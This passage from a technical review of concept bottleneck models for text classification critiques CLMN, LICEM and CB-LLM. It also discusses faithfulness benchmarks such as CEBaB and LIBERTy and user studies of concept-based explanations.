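Polarity and relevance can produce absurd results if they are read literally. For a terrible meal, where every concept counts against five stars, all the polarities are 0, all the values are 1, and the rule for five stars is completely true. To bring the class down to 0, the branch has to give a concept a polarity of 1 and a relevance of 0, which would mean that the concept strongly supports five stars and doesn't matter at all. Training can teach the branch to produce such combinations, since it only has to get the rating right, but then the two numbers no longer mean what their names suggest.

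*Towards Multi-dimensional Explanation Alignment for Medical Classification* (Hu, Lai and colleagues, 2024), which CLMN does not cite, uses the same formula in a network for medical images with nearly the same layout as CLMN. Hu and colleagues admit that the formula looks strange at first. They explain that an irrelevant concept should get the value 1, so that it drops out, and a relevant concept should get its relevance score. But the formula negates the polarity, so an irrelevant concept with a polarity of 1 gets the value 0 and determines the whole result. Even if the formula negated the relevance instead, it would still need the concept scores for its result to describe the image.

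The code Yang released with the paper may compute something more sensible than the printed formula. As of January 2026, *CLMN* had not been revised since its first version of 11 October 2025, so the formula in the paper remained uncorrected.

One of Yang's aims is to capture how concepts affect one another, for example how "not severe" changes the meaning of a disease concept. The printed rule also fails to do this, because the branch processes one concept vector at a time and no part of the formula lets one concept modify another. Any such interaction has to happen earlier, inside the encoder. Yang introduces fuzzy logic with an example rule for apples, "not red and round, or crisp", but CLMN's formula could not evaluate it because the formula has no negated concepts and no "or" between concepts. A display that showed low-polarity concepts as negated would describe a rule that the branch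 does not evaluate.

### Accuracy with four language models

Yang tested the design on the enlarged version of CEBaB with Yelp reviews. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Network | Alone | CLMN, final classifier | CLMN, rule branch | CLMN, concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 69.49 | 69.26 | 65.35 | 85.85 |
| RoBERTa | 71.21 | 71.56 | 64.68 | 87.52 |
| GPT-2 | 63.39 | 63.60 | 62.72 | 87.12 |
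| LSTM | 47.54 | 47.19 | 38.08 | 75.65 |

The final classifier is within 0.35 points of the network alone in every case, twice above it and twice below. *CLMN* doesn't report how much results vary between training runs, so these differences shouldn't count as gains or losses. They also don't show that using concepts leaves accuracy unharmed, as they would with a true bottleneck, because this classifier has access to everything that BERT has.

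The rule branch is a better test of how well the concept vectors can predict the rating, because it doesn't receive the text features directly. It scores below the final classifier by 0.9 points with GPT-2, 3.9 with BERT, 6.9 with RoBERTa and 9.1 with the LSTM. Its scores still don't measure the accuracy of a classifier that depends on named concepts, because the vectors can carry any information that helps predict the rating.

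The F1 scores for the star ratings are harder to interpret. They exceed the accuracies by about ten points or more for all four networks, with and without CLMN. In one variant, a rule branch with an accuracy of 8.35% has an F1 score of 39.52%. Such a gap is possible if a model classifies rare classes well and common ones very poorly, but that is unlikely in an untrained branch.

### Accurate rules with inaccurate concepts

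Yang also trained the BERT version with the concept loss, the rule loss or both switched off.

| Weight of the concept loss | Weight of the rule loss | Final classifier | Concepts | Rule branch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 68.63 | 71.76 | 8.35 |
| 100 | 0 | 69.57 | 87.26 | 19.59 |
| 0 | 10 | 67.51 | 26.46 | 67.32 |
| 100 | 10 | 69.26 | 85.85 | 65.35 |

The rule branch was most accurate, at 67.32%, when the model received no concept labels. The predicted concepts were then right only 26.46% of the time, less than the 33% expected from guessing among the three states at random. Training on the concepts raised their accuracy by 59 percentage points and lowered the rule branch's accuracy by two. Without these labels, nothing connects the "food" vector with food, and the model can use it to encode any useful information. The accuracy of the rule branch is therefore no evidence that its rules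 describe the food, the service or the noise.

The concept accuracies also need some caution, because the concept layer in the first version reached 71.76% without receiving any labels. It probably favoured the most common state in the data, while the layer in the third version may have favoured a rarer one. If so, the full model's 85.85% is about 14 points above what a layer can reach without learning any concept.

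Yang instead argues that the two predictions are less consistent without concept training, and that combining both losses keeps the rules correct and makes the model much more interpretable. The accuracies do not support the first claim, since the final classifier and the rule branch are only 0.19 points apart without concept training, compared with 3.91 points in the full model. Similar accuracies don't prove that the two make the same predictions, but Yang gives no other measure of consistency.

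### How often the rule and the output agree

To explain the rating, the rule branch should at least predict the same rating as the final classifier, but the paper doesn't report how often it does. With BERT, the final classifier is right on 69.26% of the reviews and the rule branch on 65.35%, so their rate of agreement could fall anywhere within a wide range.

Agreement is highest if the final classifier is right on every review that the rule branch gets right. Both are then right on 65.35% of the reviews, and they disagree on the 3.91% where only the final classifier is right. Both are wrong on the remaining 30.74%, where they could give the same wrong answer. They can therefore agree on at most 65.35% + 30.74% = 96.09% of the reviews.

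Agreement between the two is lowest when both are right on as few reviews as possible. Their accuracies add up to 134.61%, so both must be right on at least 34.61% of the reviews. In the lowest case, exactly one of them is right on each of the other reviews, so they disagree on all of those.

| Network | Lowest possible agreement | Highest possible agreement |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 34.61 | 96.09 |
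| RoBERTa | 36.24 | 93.12 |
| GPT-2 | 26.32 | 99.12 |
| LSTM | 0 | 90.89 |

The true figures are probably well above the lower limits, because both predictions use the same text features and are trained on the same ratings, so reviews that are easy for one will be easy for the other. But a model that predicts ratings on its own doesn't thereby explain another model's ratings. Yang interprets the 3.91-point gap as a sign that the concepts can't fully explain certain ratings, and describes the model as giving explicit derivations in most cases. The gap is only a lower limit on the share of reviews for which the rule supports a different rating, and the limits above allow that share to be as high as 65.39%.

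Even if the rules and the classifier always agreed, the rules might not explain the classifier's ratings. The final classifier doesn't use the rule branch's output, so deleting the branch after training wouldn't change any rating. A rule can derive four stars from the food while the classifier gives four stars because of the word "delightful". In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, such a rule may be plausible and lead to the right rating without being faithful.

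Agreement would be easy to measure by counting matching predictions on the test reviews. For the SIS, one could replace the text features with their average, leave the concept vectors in place, and count how many ratings change. In Debot and Marra's terms, that would be too lenient, because they also treat concept embeddings as a side path. A stricter test would also replace the active and inactive vectors with fixed ones, so that only the concept scores could vary with the review.

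Training could also bring the two branches closer together. The rule branch learns to predict the true ratings. If it learned to predict the final classifier's ratings instead, including the wrong ones, it would at least be trained to describe what the classifier does.

### What the paper claims and what its tables contain

*CLMN* claims in its abstract to be more accurate than existing concept-based methods across multiple datasets and language models, and to give better explanations. Its tables cover four language models but only one dataset, and they compare CLMN only with the same networks without concepts and with variants of itself, not with any other concept-based method.

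Tan and colleagues' model would have been the obvious one to compare with CLMN, since Yang starts from its shortcomings and uses the same kind of data. In Tan and colleagues' tests on the original CEBaB, adding a bottleneck lowered BERT's score by 1.5 points, compared with a drop of 0.23 for CLMN. However, these figures come from different versions of the data, and CLMN would be expected to lose less because it also reads the text directly. An informative comparison would train both models on the same reviews and also report how far each relies on its concepts.

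The paper supports its claim of better explanations with concept accuracy, rule accuracy and one illustrated review, in which the food was good, the place was loud and the meal was not filling for the price. The example shows what an explanation might look like, but not how CLMN's explanations compare with those of other models. The paper's conclusion makes a weaker claim about performance, that accuracy is competitive, and the tables support this.

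Hu and colleagues compared their medical network with other concept-based models. On lung scans for COVID-19, it reached 84.8% with a standard image network, against 55.9% for the Deep Concept Reasoner and 81.4% for the image network alone. However, their network's final classifier receives the image features directly, while the Deep Concept Reasoner must predict through a rule. Most of the difference between the two may therefore come from the side path rather than from better concepts or rules.

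### The case for separating prediction from explanation

Yang deliberately separates the final classifier from the rule branch. Yang argues that a classifier relying only on the learned concept rules would perform badly because it couldn't make full use of the text. The final classifier should therefore use all the available information, while the rule branch provides a trace of reasoning alongside it. This keeps accuracy close to that of a model without explanations, and Yang sees it as a practical way to bring interpretable systems into medicine and finance.

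The argument has some force, because a neater explanation does not make up for a worse diagnosis. The rule branch's prediction could also be useful without explaining the classifier's. A clinic might let the system handle the cases in which the two predictions agree and send the others to a doctor. Whether this would work depends on how much more often the classifier is right when they agree, which one could also compute from the existing predictions.

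For the uses Yang has in mind, though, people usually want the reasons for the decision the system actually made. If a bank refused a loan based on the final classifier but sent the applicant the rule, it would be giving a reason that played no part in the refusal, and disproving that reason would not change the decision.

Havasi and colleagues' design handles the same conflict more openly, because users can switch off the side path and accept a less accurate prediction that depends only on the concepts. CLMN's users could similarly use the rule branch's prediction as the decision, though they would lose 3.91 points with BERT. The rule would then produce the rating, but its inputs would still be polarity and relevance values that nobody can check against the review.

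## Tests with edited texts, corrected concepts and human readers

One can test an explanation such as "the good food added 1.7 stars" by rewriting the review so that the food is bad and everything else stays the same. If the explanation is faithful, the model's rating should fall by a matching amount. Researchers have run such tests on text classifiers in general, but hardly ever on concept bottleneck models. There, they have mostly corrected concept values inside the model or asked people about the explanations, and both methods reveal less about faithfulness.

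### The causal effect of a concept

CEBaB contains pairs of reviews for this test. In one pair, "average" food becomes "above average" while the service stays terrible. Suppose a classifier sorts reviews into negative, neutral and positive, and an explanation method has estimated how much the food affects the prediction. The probabilities in this example are invented.

| | Negative | Neutral | Positive |
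|---|---|---|---|
| Output for the original review | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Output for the edited review | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Actual effect of the edit | −0.40 | +0.30 | +0.10 |
| Effect that the explanation claims | −0.20 | +0.10 | +0.10 |

The third row is the individual causal concept effect, the change in the model's output when only one concept changes in the text:

effect = f(edited text) − f(original text).

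Its average over many texts is the causal concept effect, which describes the model's general behaviour. Both describe the model rather than the restaurant, so if a classifier ignores the food, the effect of the food is zero, however much diners care about it.

Abraham and colleagues compare the claimed effect with the actual one in three ways. The L2 distance is the straight-line distance between the two rows, here 0.28. The norm difference compares only their lengths, which are 0.51 for the actual effect and 0.24 for the claimed one, a difference of 0.27. The cosine distance compares only their directions. It is 0 if they point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they are opposite, and here it is 0.04. This explanation is right about which classes gain and lose, but it understates the size of the effect by about half.

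### Early results on CEBaB

The table gives the errors of seven explanation methods and a random baseline for a BERT classifier with three classes. Lower values are better.

| Method | How it estimates the effect | L2 | Cosine | Norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Guesses | 0.79 | 0.99 | 0.60 |
| Approx | Finds another review with the new value for this concept and the same values for the others | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
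| S-Learner | Fits a simple model from concept values to the classifier's output, then changes one value | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| CONEXP | Compares average outputs for reviews with different values of the concept | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| INLP | Removes the concept from the text's vector by repeated projections | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| TCAV | Measures the output's sensitivity along a direction that stands for the concept | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
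| CausaLM | Trains a second network to forget the concept | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| ConceptSHAP | Divides credit for the classifier's performance among the concepts | 0.94 | 1.21 | 0.62 |

The simplest methods did best. Approx, which looks for a similar review, had the smallest L2 and norm errors, and S-Learner had the smallest cosine error. ConceptSHAP did worse than random guessing on all three measures. Results were similar for RoBERTa and an LSTM, although for each model some other method had a slightly smaller L2 error than Approx.

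TCAV has one of the lowest L2 errors, but its directions are no better than random ones, so one measure isn't enough to judge a method. A method that always estimated almost no effect would produce this pattern, because its L2 and norm errors would both be about the length of the actual effect. TCAV's are nearly equal, at 0.56 and 0.55. If TCAV did this, even Approx's estimates were hardly closer to the actual effects, in straight-line distance, than estimates of zero for every concept would have been.

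S-Learner's result is somewhat relevant to bottlenecks because the method, like a bottleneck's label predictor, computes its output from named concept values alone. Its comparatively good result suggests that a simple function of the four concepts captures part of BERT's behaviour on these reviews, but its errors are too large for the function to replace BERT.

### LIBERTy and its generated pairs

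Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, object that CEBaB's reviews are short, that its four concepts have only simple relations, and that its edited texts are an editor's guess at what the reviewer would have written. They generate both texts of each pair from a process that they know completely:

1. They choose the concepts and decide which influence which. An equation then computes each concept's value from the concepts that influence it and a random noise term.
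2. They draw a set of concept values, a template (the outline of a text) and a persona (a few facts about the writer). GPT-4o writes a text from these with its randomness switched off, so the same input should always give the same text.
3. For the second text, they change one concept and keep the noise, the template and the persona. They recompute every concept that depends on the changed one, and GPT-4o writes the text again.

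Toker and colleagues call the result a structural counterfactual. One of their examples is an interview with James, a nurse who works in a psychiatric department. In the equations, the nurse's department depends on gender and race:

department = round(0.5 · gender + 0.4 · race + 0.4 + noise).

Gender is 1 for a man and 0 for a woman, and race is 0 for James, who is African American. With noise of 0.8, the sum is 1.7, which rounds to 2, the code for psychiatry. Changing the gender to female lowers the sum to 1.2, which rounds to 1, the code for intensive care. In the second interview, the nurse is a woman who works in intensive care.

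The measured effect of gender therefore includes the effect of the new department. CEBaB's editors instead tried to keep every other concept unchanged. Both choices are valid, but the two collections measure different effects, so an explanation can be accurate for one and not for the other.

LIBERTy has three datasets, with 3,247 pairs in total and texts that average over 300 words. In the first, the model uses an interview to predict whether a nurse will experience no violence, verbal violence or physical violence at work. In the second, it identifies a disease from a forum post about symptoms. In the third, it rates a job applicant's personal statement as weak, qualified or outstanding. Each causal graph contains at least eight concepts. In the causal graph for the disease data, the label comes before the symptoms because the disease determines them.

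Thirteen people checked samples of the generated texts. They found that the texts stated or implied 94.2% of the intended concept values, but only 84.7% in the job applications. They rated the pairs 4.44 out of 5 for how plausible it was that the first writer would have written the second text if the concept had been different. The equations don't have to be true of real nurses, because the test measures how the model responds to the texts.

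### Order-faithfulness and the scores

Many explanation methods rank concepts without estimating their effects in units of probability. For these methods, Toker and colleagues propose order-faithfulness, which checks whether a method orders two concept changes correctly. In the restaurant example, suppose improving the service would change the three probabilities by −0.20, +0.05 and +0.15, but the explanation gives −0.10, +0.05 and +0.05.

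| | Negative | Neutral | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual effect of food minus actual effect of service | −0.20 | +0.25 | −0.05 |
| Claimed effect of food minus claimed effect of service | −0.10 | +0.05 | +0.05 |
| Same sign? | Yes | Yes | No |

The signs agree for two of the three classes, so the order-faithfulness of this comparison is 0.67. The reported score is an average over many texts and pairs of changes. A perfect method scores 1, and guessing the signs would give about 0.5.

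Toker and colleagues tested eight methods on five models. They fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3, T5 and a small Qwen-2.5 on the generated data, and used Llama-3.1 and GPT-4o without fine-tuning. The table leaves out the eighth method, a combination of ConceptSHAP and TCAV, because it explains only a model's general behaviour. "Error" is the mean of the L2, cosine and norm errors.

| Method | Error, average | Order-faithfulness, average | Error on DeBERTa | Error on GPT-4o |
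|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match by a DeBERTa fine-tuned on the task | 0.34 | 0.74 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| Match by concept probabilities | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| Match by concept values (Approx) | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Match by a general sentence-embedding model | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| Match by an untuned DeBERTa | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| Edited texts written by Gemini | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
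| LEACE (erases the concept from the vector) | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.62 | – |

The matching methods look for existing texts that have the new concept value but are otherwise similar to the original, and differ in how they measure similarity. The best of them uses a DeBERTa that Toker and colleagues fine-tuned on the same task as the explained models. Using this DeBERTa helps most when the explained model is also a fine-tuned DeBERTa, and the method's lead over the next one shrinks from 0.18 on DeBERTa to 0.04 on GPT-4o. LEACE's averages cover only the disease data and the fine-tuned models, so they aren't directly comparable with the others.

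Using texts edited by a language model was the best method when Gat and colleagues tested it on CEBaB in 2023, but on LIBERTy its order-faithfulness was no better than chance. Toker and colleagues suggest that humans and language models both make small edits, so the method scores well on CEBaB by imitating human editors. It probably also matters that Gemini has no access to LIBERTy's equations, whereas the matching methods search among texts that those equations produced. The main comparison also didn't use the best available prompt. In a separate test on the job applications, its prompt had an average error of 0.57, compared with 0.54 for one that told Gemini to keep all other concepts fixed. That difference is too small to change which method comes first.

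For general explanations, the methods had to rank the concepts by their average effect on a model. In three examples that Toker and colleagues print, the fine-tuned match found all three of the most influential concepts in one example and two of the three in each of the others. They could apply the combination of ConceptSHAP and TCAV to two of these examples, and it found only one of the three concepts in each.

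The same pairs show how strongly each model reacts to a concept. Toker and colleagues report that GPT-4o is less sensitive to race, gender and age, and they attribute this to training against bias. Their figures support the claim of lower sensitivity for the job applications. But in the nurse interviews, changing the race moved GPT-4o's output by 0.72 on their scale, more than it moved any other model's. The effect built into the data was 0.48.

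### What the test would look like for a bottleneck

Toker and colleagues list concept bottleneck models among the main families of concept-based explanation and write that they evaluate representative methods from those families. But none of the eight methods or five models they test is a concept bottleneck, so the best available benchmark does not directly test whether a bottleneck's explanations are faithful.

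Applying it would be easy, because a bottleneck states the effect of each concept itself. Take the linear restaurant equation and the review of average food and terrible service. Suppose the edit raises the food score from 0.3 to 0.7, as it should, but also raises the service score from 0.1 to 0.3, because the encoder reacts to the friendlier tone. The rating then rises by

1.84 × 0.4 + 0.98 × 0.2 = 0.93 stars.

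The model's explanation attributes 0.74 of this rise to the food and 0.20 to the service. But the service is as terrible as before, and the edit to the food caused the whole rise. Correcting the food score inside the model would not reveal this mistake, because it leaves the service score unchanged. Editing the text does reveal it, because the edited text passes through the encoder, the part of the model that people can't interpret.

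In LIBERTy's pairs, changing James's gender in the text also changes his department, but replacing the gender score in a bottleneck leaves the department score unchanged. A fair comparison would have to replace both scores or use pairs in which only the gender differs.

### Corrected concepts

Most tests of text bottlenecks are interventions, in which researchers replace the concept values midway through the model. Tan and colleagues tested both correct and random values on CEBaB. The random values are a useful control because they lowered accuracy, which shows that the label predictor uses the concept values even when they are wrong.

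Sun and colleagues removed a concept instead of correcting it. They switched off "overpriced" in their classifier for Yelp reviews, reasoning that what counts as expensive varies between people and places. This changed the predicted sentiment of 2,726 test reviews from negative to positive. One of these reviews praised the lobster tails but complained about the price. A separate language model classified 2,162 of the 2,726 reviews, or 79%, as calling the place overpriced.

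This is decent evidence that the predictions depended on that concept value and that the value was related to price. The evidence would be stronger with a comparison figure for the negative reviews whose predictions did not change, because complaints about price are common in bad reviews. The predictions for the other 564 reviews also depended on "overpriced", although the checking model found no clear complaint about price in them.

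To test LICEM, which generates a new linear equation for each text, De Santis and colleagues randomly replaced concept scores with human labels, gradually raising the probability of replacement. They summarise the gain in accuracy as the area under the curve of gain against probability. If the probability runs from 0 to 1 and the gains are 0, 2, 4, 5 and 6 points at equal intervals, the area is 3.5, roughly the average gain. The table gives this area for models that learned from human concept labels and for models that took their concepts from Mixtral's yes-or-no answers.

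| Model | CEBaB, human labels | Italian comments, human labels | Drug reviews, human labels | CEBaB, Mixtral | Italian comments, Mixtral | Drug reviews, Mixtral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar bottleneck, linear | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 2.9 | 4.8 | 2.5 |
| Concept Embedding Model | 1.9 | 10.1 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| Deep Concept Reasoner | 1.3 | 4.5 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 3.3 | 4.1 |
| LICEM | 2.9 | 5.4 | 3.1 | 3.0 | 5.4 | 3.1 |

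LICEM gained most in four of the six columns. Its lead over the scalar bottleneck on CEBaB with Mixtral's answers is smaller than the variation between runs. Its result for the Italian comments is 5.416 in both settings, which is odd because the two sources of concept values differ a lot in quality there. Its two results for the drug reviews, 3.135 and 3.136, are nearly identical. These matches may be a coincidence or a copying error.

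De Santis and colleagues trained all the models with concept embeddings to respond to corrections, by intervening with a probability of 0.5 during training. The results therefore show that training can make these models responsive, but not that a model responds to corrections simply because its explanations take the form of an equation.

### Why a responsive model can still leak

The Concept Embedding Model has the largest gain in the table, 10.1, but its label predictor uses vectors that no person can interpret. A strong response to corrections does not rule out leakage, so the gain does not show that this model is the most trustworthy for the Italian comments.

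LICEM can respond well to corrected concepts and still leak information. Suppose a reviewer loved the food and resents the bill but still recommends the restaurant. The network encodes the resentment by giving "good food" a weight of only 0.5 and setting the bias to −0.3. The encoder has also scored the food too low, at 0.2. The sum is 0.5 × 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.2, which gives a positive review a probability of 45%. After someone corrects the food score to 1, the sum is 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 and the probability is 55%. The prediction is now right, so the correction counts as a success in the test. But the weight and the bias still encode the resentment, and neither is labelled as information about the bill.

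A correction changes the score and leaves the rest of the calculation unchanged, so it can show that the score influences the result, but not how much other information does. The corrected values also come from people who read the review, so part of the gain reflects how useful human labels are. The gain is the right measure for a user who wants to repair predictions, but it doesn't measure faithfulness.

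### LICEM's causal effects

De Santis and colleagues also report causal concept effects for LICEM, but they change the concept scores inside the model rather than the texts. Food and service had the largest effects in the CEBaB tests, as did joy and trust in the tests on Italian comments. LICEM's effects were on average at least as large as those of the Concept Embedding Model, and larger than those of the Deep Concept Reasoner and the scalar bottleneck. De Santis and colleagues conclude that LICEM relies more on the concept scores than on the embeddings, and so should suffer less from leakage.

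The order of the concepts is sensible, since food and service also matter most to CEBaB's human raters. The conclusion about leakage doesn't follow. In LICEM, raising a concept's score from 0 to 1 changes the sum for a class by exactly the weight the network generated for that concept. The test therefore mostly measures the size of the weights, which the network computes from the embeddings. An embedding full of unnamed information can produce a large weight, which makes the concept appear to have a large causal effect.

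LICEM's special feature is that it sets the concept weights separately for each review, and averaging hides this. If the network gives food a weight of 3 in one review and 0 in another, the average is 1.5, the same as for a model that uses 1.5 for every review. The causal effects therefore can't show whether food deserved more weight in the first review than in the second.

An explanation is faithful if it accurately describes the effect that the concept has, whether large or small, so a large effect alone does not make an explanation faithful. In LICEM, the bars of the chart match the last calculation by construction. That part needs no experiment, but the step from the text to the weights does.

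In De Santis and colleagues' main example, a patient mentions side effects but adds that most other medicines cause them too, and LICEM gives the side effects little weight. Editing the text could test whether the added remark is the reason. If it is, deleting it should make the weight much more negative. Adding a complaint about the price of the drug should leave the weight unchanged. On CEBaB, one could edit only what a review says about the food and check whether the bias and the bars for service, ambiance and noise stay the same.

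### What readers prefer and what they can predict

De Santis and colleagues asked 46 people, from beginners in machine learning to experts, seven questions about explanations of randomly chosen CEBaB reviews. In one task, participants saw a LICEM chart and a rule from the Deep Concept Reasoner, and picked the more plausible one or neither. Beginners and experts both preferred LICEM. Experts chose it nearly 80% of the time, more often than the researchers had expected.

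This task measures plausibility. The Deep Concept Reasoner actually evaluates its rules, so a strange rule can accurately describe a strange decision. Replacing it with a more natural rule would not better explain what the model did.

In the other task, participants saw an explanation and had to guess the model's prediction. De Santis and colleagues report that both groups did well with LICEM's charts. This tests usefulness, because people have to be able to follow an explanation for it to help them. But it doesn't test faithfulness either, since everyone could guess correctly if the explanation were just the predicted label.

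Sun and colleagues collected ratings through the online marketplace Mechanical Turk, with three workers per question. They call both of their measures "faithfulness". For "activation faithfulness", workers saw a concept and the texts with the highest values for it, and rated from 1 to 5 how well the texts matched the concept. Sun and colleagues again compare their method with their stand-in for C3M and Text Bottleneck Models.

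| Data | CB-LLM | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| SST2 (film reviews) | 3.47 | 3.47 |
| Yelp | 4.33 | 2.67 |
| AG News | 4.53 | 2.73 |
| DBpedia | 4.13 | 2.13 |
| Average | 4.12 | 2.75 |

This task partly tests faithfulness, because it checks whether a concept's value matches the property the concept is named after. However, it covers only the highest values, so a concept that responds to any enthusiastic review could do well if its top few texts happen to mention good food. CB-LLM's training also set a concept to zero in every text from a class other than the concept's own, so the top texts for "amazing flavors" are likely to be at least positive.

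In the "contribution faithfulness" test, workers compared two models' explanations of the same text, each a list of the concepts that contributed most to the prediction. About half of the judgements favoured CB-LLM, clearly or slightly, and fewer favoured the rival. The workers could not know what had produced either prediction, so they could only judge which list seemed more reasonable, a quality that Jacovi and Goldberg call plausibility.

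### Whether the concepts help people decide

People may want an explanation mainly to decide when to trust a model. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, tested this in two experiments. In the first, 363 people classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent. In the second, 342 people decided which of two sparrow species a photograph showed. Each person classified ten items with one of four levels of support: none, the model's label, the label with its concepts, or the label with concepts that they could change to see a new prediction.

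Each model had six concepts. The email concepts included "time pressure" and "reply request", which leave some room for interpretation. The bird concepts, such as a striped chest, were easier to see. Bogani and colleagues trained the concept encoder and the linear label predictor separately. They chose the items so that the model was right on eight of every ten. The table gives the participants' accuracy in percent.

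| Support | Emails | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76 | 73 |
| Label | 81 | 79 |
| Label and concepts | 83 | 82 |
| Label and changeable concepts | 83 | 83 |

With the emails, all three kinds of support helped, and the differences between them were not statistically significant. With the birds, only the two versions with concepts were significantly better than no support, and neither was significantly better than the label alone. People who accepted every label would have reached 80%, so even the best-supported groups scored only three percentage points higher.

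Concepts did help with some of the model's mistakes. When the model misclassified an email, people who saw its concepts answered correctly 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the label. The difference is only just significant (p = 0.047), but it is the clearest sign that seeing concepts can alert readers of text to a wrong prediction.

People who could change the concept values were more likely to change wrong values than right ones. They changed 22% of the wrong values and 9% of the right ones in the emails, and 33% and 5% in the bird photographs. This made no difference on the emails, where 82% of answers were right after a change and 83% without one. On the bird photographs, 88% of answers were right after a change and 79% without one.

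About a third of the people who could change the concepts never did. When Bogani and colleagues left them out, accuracy on the birds rose to 86%, significantly above the 79% for the label alone (p = 0.049). Their claim that a concept bottleneck can beat a model without explanations depends on this comparison. But the people who remained had chosen to use the tool and may have been more careful. Bogani and colleagues reply that the same selection did not raise accuracy on the emails. This weakens the objection, but careful people may still gain more where the concepts are easy to see. Bogani and colleagues had already excluded 209 of the 551 people recruited for the bird experiment for failing attention checks or leaving the page too often.

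Trust did not rise with the amount of explanation, and the overall ratings did not differ significantly between the kinds of support. People who had changed concepts agreed less strongly that the system could do better than a novice, compared with those who saw only the label. Their lower rating may be reasonable, as they had just seen some of the model's mistakes.

The experiments measure usefulness, which the other two user studies hardly address, but they can't establish that the displayed concepts were faithful to how the model made its predictions. A convincing panel of concepts from an unrelated model might also make people look more closely at an email. Comparing the two panels would show how much of the benefit depends on displaying the concepts the model actually used.
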